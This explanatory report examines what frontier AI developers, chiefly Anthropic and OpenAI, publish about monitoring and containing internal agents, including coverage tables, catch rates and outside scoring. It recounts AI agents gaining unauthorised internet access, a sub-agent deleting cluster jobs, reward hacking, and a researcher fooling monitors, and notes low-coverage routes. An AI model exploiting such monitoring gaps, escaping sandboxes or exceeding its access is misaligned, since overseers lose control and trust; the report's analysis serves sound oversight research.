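# What frontier AI developers disclose about human control and containment of their systems

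## What disclosure of control and containment means

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use those models in their own work as agents, which write code, run experiments and operate computers with little human help. They also publish documents about how they keep these agents under human control. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had expanded its "offline monitoring" to cover "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". The post followed a summer in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

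A reader can check very little in that sentence. "Offline" has a fairly definite meaning. Software reviews the record of what an agent did afterwards, so this kind of monitoring can catch a harmful action but cannot stop it. "Most" could mean 51 percent of usage or 99 percent. "Other" excludes high-risk evaluations and training, which Anthropic covered separately. The company gave no figure for how much misbehaviour the monitoring flags, and named nobody outside the company who had confirmed the expansion. The sentence may well be true, but it is not a checkable claim, meaning one specific enough that an outsider with stated access could find it false.

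### Control, containment, alignment and misuse

A control measure is a safeguard meant to keep an AI system under human direction even if the system tries to act against that direction. Examples include logging an agent's commands, monitoring the logs, and requiring a person's approval before the agent changes a live system. Containment means keeping a system within the computers, networks and permissions that its operators gave it, and restricting it or shutting it down if it leaves them.

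Control and containment overlap, but they fail in different ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and uses "containment" only for the limits. Supervision depends on people's attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93 percent of the permission requests they saw, and looked less closely as the number of requests grew. Limits do not depend on attention, since an agent cannot leak a password that never enters its environment. But they can make an agent harder to monitor. Some corporate customers found that the isolation around Claude also blocked their own security software from monitoring it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, extends this point to the whole industry, arguing that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what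 AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see.

Alignment means training a model to have the right goals, so that it behaves well without anyone stopping it. Control measures are for when that training fails. A company can need more of them even as its models become better aligned. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Staff gave the more capable model broader work and checked on it less often, so its rare failures could do more damage.

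The distinction also affects what companies are willing to publish. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that a description of alignment training will generally not reveal a specific weakness, whereas details of a monitor might help someone get past it. Companies are therefore likely to write more freely about alignment than about control, but even a long account of a model's alignment does not explain what would happen if the model misbehaved.

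Safeguards against misuse are aimed at customers. A typical example is a classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden kinds) that blocks requests for malware. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the industry's own taxonomy, puts such classifiers in a category of detection tools that developers can use against either misuse or misalignment, so a company's paragraph about "classifiers" may leave it unclear which problem they address. In the summer's incidents, the Claude models involved were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. That left containment, and Anthropic conceded that in the incidents it reported on July 30 it had relied largely on one layer of it, the configuration of the test environment. That configuration was wrong, and readers could not have learned this from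 descriptions of the public product's misuse safeguards.

### Why internal deployment matters

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Some researchers reserve the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that its developer uses on "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's own research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This definition seems more useful because the danger comes from what the model can access. A misaligned or compromised model with that access could skew safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors.

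That reach has grown quickly. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its engineers recall that they would have rejected this outright a year earlier.

Customers, academics, journalists and rival companies test public models, and some of them publish what they find, but they can't test an agent that is only used inside the company that built it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. The public can learn about the control of Model 2 only from Anthropic or from people to whom Anthropic gives access.

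### Where companies disclose

Information about control leaves a company through seven main channels, each with its own readers.

| Channel | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds | Policymakers, outside groups that score companies, the company's own staff |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model, published with that model | Customers, researchers, journalists |
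| Risk report | A periodic argument about how large the risk from current models is, including models in internal use only | Safety researchers, the board, outside reviewers |
| Roadmap | Goals for future safeguards and progress towards them | Staff, the board, policy analysts |
| Incident account | What a system did in a particular failure and what the company changed afterwards | Affected organisations, other developers, security specialists, the press |
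| Securities filing | Business facts and risks that a company selling securities to the public must disclose | Investors and securities regulators |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Risk assessments or incident details that the public does not see | The regulator's staff |

Safety frameworks are the oldest company-wide AI policies covered here. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The current version of Anthropic's framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also sets the terms for two of the other channels, roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, rather than hard commitments. It promises a risk report every three to six months, whether or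 not it has released anything.

When a document is published affects what it discloses. A system card comes out with a release, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. A risk report can fill that gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition, covers Model 2 and includes an appendix on the monitoring of internal use, with a heading for the monitoring's limitations. Companies publish incident accounts in response to events. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By October, Anthropic wanted to publish such accounts more often, and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) was part of that effort. It left out the names of the organisations involved and some detail about each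 case, partly because the organisations asked and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Securities filings and confidential reports carry legal weight that a blog post may lack, but neither gives the public much information about control. Securities filings are written to inform investors. A confidential report, such as the quarterly summary on internal use that California's SB 53 requires, may contain the relevant information but reach only a few officials.

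### Four grades of claim

A single document can contain both a vague promise and a precise measurement, so the type of document is a poor guide to how far a reader can rely on its claims. It helps to sort the claims themselves into four grades: a stated intention, a stated practice, a measured result with its method, and a result that an outsider has verified. A developer's claim about monitoring its internal agents, for example, could fall into any of the four.

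A developer can also state an intention, such as "we will monitor our internal agents". The Responsible Scaling Policy includes an ambitious example among Anthropic's plans for when AI can automate AI research. In an "eyes on everything" state, the company would keep logs of all critical development activity and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. Outsiders can watch for an announcement that Anthropic has reached this state and can notice if a later version of the policy drops the goal, but the plan is not evidence about what Anthropic monitors today.

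The August 31 sentence, "we monitor most internal use", describes a current practice, so an employee or an investigator could contradict it. It also gives later readers a baseline for comparison. Anthropic's policy helps a little, because it commits the company either to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to report noteworthy departures. But "most" is consistent with a wide range of monitoring levels.

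A measured result would give two numbers, coverage and the catch rate, and explain how the developer tested its monitoring. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the monitoring examines. The catch rate is the share of misbehaviour within that activity that it flags, measured by planting examples. Anthropic's April update comes close. It lists which kinds of internal traffic the company's monitors read in full and which they only sampled, then gives results from several tests. One monitor flagged 96 percent of simulated sabotage conversations selected for stealth, but only 72 percent of shorter synthetic examples. It also flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic, which gives some idea of the volume of alerts.

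With numbers like these a reader can do some arithmetic. If misbehaviour is spread evenly over watched and unwatched activity, the share that monitoring flags overall is coverage multiplied by catch rate. Take the 72 percent figure. At 51 percent coverage, monitoring would flag about 37 percent of all misbehaviour; at 99 percent coverage, about 71 percent. Both fit the word "most". The even spread is an assumption, though Anthropic made a similar one in April, when it judged that its gaps in coverage probably acted like a fixed cut in the catch rate and not like a hole that the model would seek out. (The calculation is also crude in the other direction, since an agent that misbehaves over many steps gives the monitor many chances.)

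The final grade is a verified result, meaning that "an outsider with access to the monitoring tested it and reported what they found". The nearest case in Anthropic's April update is a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's offline monitoring and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. Anthropic reported that it had patched some of them and that none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. But searching for weaknesses does not verify the coverage figures, and the severity ranking is Anthropic's own.

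Outside review can also fall well short of verification. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review relatively lightweight, and disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. They also said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a document can spot a weak argument much more easily than a wrong number. The blogger Zvi went through the same report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* and found several of its claims about alignment hard to evaluate as an outsider.

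A disclosure can get a high grade even when the news is bad. For example, a measured catch rate of 72 percent is less reassuring than an unsupported claim that monitoring works, but it is much better evidence.

### Missing evidence and missing safeguards

A containment plan is a written procedure, fixed in advance, that specifies who revokes, restricts or shuts off what once a system resists control. If a company's publications contain no such plan, an outside reader cannot tell whether the company lacks this safeguard or has a good plan that it has not published.

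Anthropic's disclosures include examples of both a missing safeguard and missing evidence. In its August 31 post, the company acknowledged that its work to expand monitoring of internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the April update, Anthropic said that its monitoring had known weaknesses but moved the fuller description to a redacted version, to keep the details out of future models' searches and training data. A marked redaction, unlike silence, lets readers know that the evidence exists and that someone decided to withhold it. Anthropic's policy is to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report.

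The opposite mistake is to assume that a safeguard works because a developer has described it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security-minded blogger's reading of that report, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier in its category for known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, Anthropic would have said in good faith that the classifier was working, and it would have been wrong. That classifier guards against misuse, but other kinds of safeguards could fail unnoticed in the same way.

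Companies may also have too little evidence about their own systems. Anthropic's July search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This result is far stronger than July's, but it covers only activity that left a transcript. Zvi's list of the August report's disclosures includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. When nobody was monitoring the agents, a company's report that it found no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that none occurred.

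When a public document doesn't mention a safeguard, readers can conclude that it wasn't disclosed there, but they can't conclude from that alone that it isn't in place. The omission can still be weak evidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may hold back evidence about safeguards when that evidence would make them look weak. If a company publishes catch rates for one monitor and nothing about another, a reader can reasonably become a little more doubtful about the second.

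## What the companies publish about control and containment

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how they monitor their internal agents, so some of their claims about control count as measured results, the third of the four grades. Most of their other claims about control are stated practices or stated intentions. They have published much less about how they would shut down a system that resisted control.

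### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was the company's fifth version that year. Its central table lists dangerous capabilities and, in separate columns, what Anthropic plans to do about each one and what it recommends for the whole industry. The entry most relevant to control is about misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.

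In its own column, Anthropic promises that its risk reports will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. It doesn't commit there to any particular monitor, minimum coverage or shutdown procedure. The firm commitment is therefore to disclose the state of its controls, which Anthropic could do by reporting honestly that they were weak.

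Under the more demanding industry column, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects such an argument to combine several kinds of evidence, including code review, limits on what models can access, monitoring of internal use, and tests showing that models cannot commit sabotage unnoticed. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

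Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. That reasoning may be right, but the change leaves outsiders with fewer ways to detect when the company breaks a commitment.

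Anthropic also revised two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, between its February and August risk reports. Zvi expects any frontier developer to modify a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the written thresholds are a poor guide to what a company will do in either case.

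Anthropic says it plans to apply its heaviest safeguards to models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. These safeguards would include the "eyes on everything" logging it has set as a goal. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing internal usage rules. It also recommends that anyone assessing risk at that stage consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

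### How much internal traffic Anthropic monitors

The August risk report is much more specific about current practice. Anthropic published it on August 14, with July 15 as the cutoff for what it covers. Two automated monitors, both built on Claude models, review internal traffic after the fact. One reads only what the model wrote, while the other also reads the prompt. The blogger at ai.rud.is set out how much each of them examines:

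| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

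Roughly half of the text that passes through agent software eventually reaches the fuller monitor. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 agent runs a week to Anthropic's control researchers, who read them.

One of the report's main arguments is that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe from inside Anthropic, and that staff would probably catch at least one. A reader can test this with the rates above. If a monitor has coverage *s* and catch rate *c*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *sc*)ⁿ.

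A perfect monitor (*c* = 1) would have about a 94 percent chance of flagging at least one of ten attempts where Anthropic examines 25 percent of the traffic. Where Anthropic examines 0.2 percent, the chance falls to 2 percent for ten attempts and is only 18 percent for a hundred. The argument is therefore strong for ordinary coding agents but weak for the less common routes.

This calculation treats each attempt as independent and leaves out Anthropic's other safeguards. Like the earlier arithmetic on coverage, it assumes that a model would not seek out the routes with less monitoring. If an attempt left traces in several kinds of traffic, the monitor would be more likely to detect it than the formula implies.

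Some agent use falls outside the table. In one case, an employee ran an agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. One of the agent's sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff learned about the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

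The same blogger writes that the cyber incidents behind the change in Anthropic's risk rating all happened on the route with 0.2 percent coverage. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the most important of those tests, and the table describes Anthropic's internal traffic. The coverage figures are more useful than the blogger's inference from them.

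Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which included the catch rates, Anthropic corrected its description of METR's attack on its monitoring to say that the researcher had tested one key component, not the full system.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had, and it concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models doing their planning where a monitor can read it.

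### What Anthropic blocks

Anthropic relies on what the August report calls "blocking interventions" to stop harmful actions before they happen. These include security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), isolated test environments, review of code changes, and classifiers that can block an agent's actions.

Anthropic added on August 31 that its most autonomous forms of internal agent use run either in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, or under a classifier. Automated review also checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. These are gated actions by the definition used here, because an agent can proceed only after a monitor approves. Anthropic describes them as current practice, but it doesn't say how often the classifiers let a harmful action through.

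After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a real-time classifier for its test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Each classifier ends a single task after a single flag, so neither is quite a circuit breaker, which would halt activity more widely after a surge of flags.

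Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar measures:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify the configuration each time.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when it isn't.
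- Write the permitted targets and actions into every prompt.
- Monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic reports that it follows the same practices. This is a fairly good example of a stated practice because an outside tester could deny that it received these requirements or that Anthropic enforced them.

Other safeguards limit what an agent could reach if it got out of its sandbox. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and has reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to model weights or customer data. The August report lists ten security controls for model weights, including a requirement that two people approve access and a bandwidth limit on outgoing data.

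Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of those ten controls without identifying which six, so public readers cannot tell whether any particular control has an undisclosed caveat. It designed the protections to withstand criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or nation states with novel attacks. A capable AI agent working inside the company resembles an insider in some respects. The list of controls therefore gives limited assurance about a model that is good at hacking and already has broad access.

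Anthropic also carries out an alignment review before it uses a new model more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights the 24-hour version that Anthropic introduced with Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and that a short review could not properly test long-running agents. The institute concludes that developers should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The evidence supports at least the narrower point that developers can learn little from a good 24-hour result about an agent that will run for much longer.

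### Pausing work at Anthropic

Anthropic has stopped some of its own work on safety grounds. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task). In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. After the July incidents it paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly paused its internal ones, and halted higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments still needed manual review at the end of August.

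The company gives dates and durations for these practices, so employees or testing partners could dispute its account. It also showed that it is willing to slow product development, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopping most new product features for a time.

But a pause that managers decide on after discovering a problem is different from a containment plan. Anthropic did not say who can order such a pause, what would trigger the next one, or which permissions staff would revoke first. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's February risk report has a section on response, but no full written containment plan has been found in the company's public material.

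People can also mishandle a correct alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These errors would not appear in the monitor's catch rate, which measures only whether the monitor flagged a problem.

### Why Anthropic changed its risk rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". In April it kept that rating but judged the risk higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

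The August argument begins with a formula. Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each type it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists (*P*), the expected harm if it does (*H*), and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent (*U*):

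Risk = *P*₁*H*₁*U*₁ + *P*₂*H*₂*U*₂ + *P*₃*H*₃*U*₃

Control measures enter the formula mainly through *U*. Better monitoring or faster shutdown would reduce the total even if the models stayed the same.

Much of the argument depends on a separate claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If models cannot hide their planning, the absence of suspicious reasoning in the logs is good evidence that they are not planning anything, but it is much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

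Together, the claims pointed to a "very low" risk. Anthropic chose the higher rating of "low", citing caution and "increased uncertainty". According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the live internet. AISI ran the relevant challenge between July 25 and 28, after the report's cutoff date, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

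Anthropic deserves credit for letting awkward new evidence affect the rating. But it made the adjustment outside the formula and published no rule for how much uncertainty should raise a rating, so outsiders cannot work out whether one more similar incident would have led to "moderate".

Zvi also points out that, on Anthropic's own terms, the overall rating could hardly have been "very low". Anthropic rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

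Zvi agrees with the final rating but disputes parts of the argument for it. He is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's systems, or that the harm would be small if one did. He also objects to Anthropic's claim that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. Safeguards designed around those eight do not show how the company would handle a route not on the list. The summer's incidents lend some support to that objection, because Anthropic had not noticed unintended internet access in its own tests until it went looking.

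A rating like "low" is a conclusion Anthropic drew from claims of very different quality, so it doesn't belong to any of the four grades. A reader can learn more from the sampling rates than from the rating.

Investors can also consult Anthropic's prospectus. The company began selling shares to the public on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A warning in a prospectus can show that a company takes a risk seriously enough to include it in a legal document, but it is not evidence that a particular monitor or shutdown procedure works.

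### Outside review of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic aims to have credible outside parties review its risk reports. Zvi noted that at the time of the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body at Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so. The report did include a review by Claude, which raised some of the same concerns as Zvi. Such a review may find real errors, but it is not outside verification, because Anthropic developed Claude.

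In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training processes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge and argues that METR could not fill this role, partly because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

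Anthropic acted on the pledge within weeks, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues had been subject to such a veto.

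A company that lost its veto could still influence what the public read. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

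In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It was less reassuring than Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Anthropic was also less sure of this part of its August report than of earlier ones. Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in its models' capabilities.

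METR's disagreement suggests that it did more than endorse the company's text. But both November documents concern the pace of AI research, and neither verifies how much agent activity Anthropic monitors or how quickly its staff could stop an agent.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. For the latter, OpenAI would accept evidence that the model follows instructions, independent monitoring that would detect harmful actions, or limits built into the surrounding system. These count as intentions until the company reports which ones it has in place for a particular model.

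OpenAI provided more concrete evidence in March 2026, when it described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of agent runs. Three of the results stand out:

- No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.
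- About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff.
- The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others besides.

The first result, zero cases of scheming, could mean that there were none or that OpenAI's monitor missed them. A seeded test, in which staff plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor flags, would help to distinguish these explanations. Some deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff did trigger alerts, but readers cannot calculate a catch rate without also knowing how many tests failed to trigger one.

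The comparison with employee reports has a related weakness, because employees probably notice obvious misbehaviour more often than subtle misbehaviour. A monitor could flag every case employees reported and still miss the most important ones. Even so, the comparison is a real check that OpenAI could have failed, and it uses an independent source.

OpenAI's moderate alerts amount to fewer than one in ten thousand monitored runs, while one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, which use different alert thresholds and count different things. A low rate might result from better-behaved agents, a narrower definition of misbehaviour or a less sensitive monitor.

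OpenAI's staff have said that several monitors read each agent run, including some built on older models. If a company uses its strongest model to monitor copies of the same model, the monitor might deliberately fail to report their misbehavior. Using older models reduces that risk, though they may be less able to interpret what a newer agent is doing.

At the time of the March account, OpenAI's monitor reviewed the actions of the company's internal coding agents only after the agents had taken them. OpenAI hoped to make the monitor faster, which could eventually allow it to check actions before they run.

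Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also slowing the release of a model, Astra, because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay limited customers' use of Astra but did not by itself restrict OpenAI's own use, so it provides little evidence about how OpenAI controlled the model internally.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google addressed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It proposed first to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. Google recognised that this would no longer be enough once a model could reason effectively in ways that a monitor could not follow, and said that further measures would need research. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Google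 followed the framework with an AI Control Roadmap in July 2026. The framework's provisions are intentions, and in the roadmap only the measures that Google describes as already running count as practices.

xAI came closer than most to describing an emergency response. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, it listed steps it might take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, including loss of control. It could notify the authorities, revoke the access of the accounts involved, and temporarily shut down the whole system if continuing to run it would materially raise the risk. That is the outline of a containment plan. But xAI wrote that it "may" take these steps, and a full plan would also specify who decides, how quickly, and how staff would shut down an agent running inside the company instead of a customer's account.

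Microsoft and Meta both published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft included advanced autonomy among the capabilities it tracks and promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta's framework at that time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the framework's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Both promises concern whether to continue with a model and do not cover how the company would regain control of an agent that was already running.

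In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a joint framework in July 2025 that treats loss of control as one of its main categories of risk. The framework does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Many leading Chinese models also have open weights. Their developers can restrict the agents on their own computers, but they cannot revoke or shut off copies that outsiders have downloaded.

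### The highest grade for each safeguard

The table compares the two companies that have published the monitoring figures described above. "None found" means only that no such claim turned up.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Measured result: share examined for each type of traffic | Measured result: number of runs monitored and alerts by severity |
| Monitor testing | Verified result for one component, which METR attacked; measured catch rates for others | Measured result of limited value: comparison with employee reports |
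| Gated actions | Stated practice: classifiers that block actions, and automated review of code changes | None found in current use for internal coding agents |
| Circuit breakers | None found; the nearest measure ends a single task | None found |
| Containment plan | No full plan found; individual pauses are a stated practice | None found |
| Outside review of controls | Verified result for one monitoring component; broader reviews relied on Anthropic's documents or covered other subjects | None found for internal monitoring |

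## Outside scoring of the public documents

Several groups outside the companies have systematically read and scored these publications. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives some reasons for doing so: graders may find gaps in a company's policy, public grades may push companies to compete for better ones, and regulators who may one day have to judge such policies need time to learn how. The method's main weakness is that graders see mostly what companies choose to publish, so a company may score low on a safeguard it has but hasn't disclosed.

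### Guidelight's control assessment

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards scored five companies on control alone. Nolan (2026), in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind*, describes Guidelight as a nonprofit founded by Steven Adler, a former safety chief at OpenAI. Adler had already argued for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies as a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), and he told Nolan that the companies' current approaches were "broadly known to be too weak".

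Guidelight compared public documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with its own Control standard, which covers six practices. Two scorers rated each practice from 0 to 5, and a third reconciled their ratings. Guidelight invited the companies to correct errors and set a cut-off of August 18. The scores could therefore reflect Anthropic's risk report of August 14, which gives its sampling rates for internal traffic, but not the wider monitoring and real-time classifier that Anthropic announced in a post on August 31.

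No company had fully implemented any of the basic safeguards, according to Guidelight. The companies did better at recording and reviewing what their agents do than at preventing or containing misbehaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI were the strongest. Google had the most detailed plans for future controls, while Meta and xAI were far behind on most criteria. For most of the companies, Guidelight found little public evidence of a detailed, tested plan for containing a serious incident.

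Guidelight's researchers also concluded that a misbehaving AI could disable the companies' current controls or overwhelm them with many attacks. Public documents can't fully support that conclusion. They better support the narrower claim that the companies have given outsiders little reason to believe their controls would survive such an attack.

The two leading companies tied. Anthropic scored five 3s and one 0, and OpenAI scored three 3s and three 2s:

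Anthropic: (5 × 3 + 0) / 6 = 2.50

OpenAI: (3 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 6 = 2.50

Guidelight found moderate evidence for five of Anthropic's practices and nothing it could credit for the sixth, while it found some evidence for all six of OpenAI's. Averaging the scores treats the practices as substitutes, so good logging makes up for a missing shutdown procedure. In an emergency it might not, because staff who get an accurate alarm still need to know which permissions to revoke and who is allowed to revoke them.

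Anthropic's 0 is probably for its containment plan. Guidelight found all the companies weakest at prevention and containment, and by the cut-off Anthropic had described several preventive measures but no full plan for containment. If the 0 is for containment, counting that practice double breaks the tie in OpenAI's favor. Anthropic's average falls to 2.14 (15/7), while OpenAI's becomes 2.43 (17/7) if its containment score is 2, or 2.57 (18/7) if it is 3. If the 0 is for another practice, Anthropic's average rises to 2.57, which at least matches OpenAI's. Judging each company by its weakest practice would separate them further, with Anthropic at 0 and OpenAI at 2.

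OpenAI's 2s look too high, though. It has published little about gated actions, circuit breakers or a containment plan for its internal agents. Guidelight may have given partial credit for intentions, such as OpenAI's hope of making its monitor fast enough to check actions before they run. If so, a developer could score a 2 instead of a 0 by stating a vague plan, and OpenAI's 2s wouldn't show that it is better prepared to shut down an agent.

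### Control in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from safety frameworks to military use. It gathered evidence up to June 3 and published the results in July. Seven experts assigned the grades, each in the domains they knew best.

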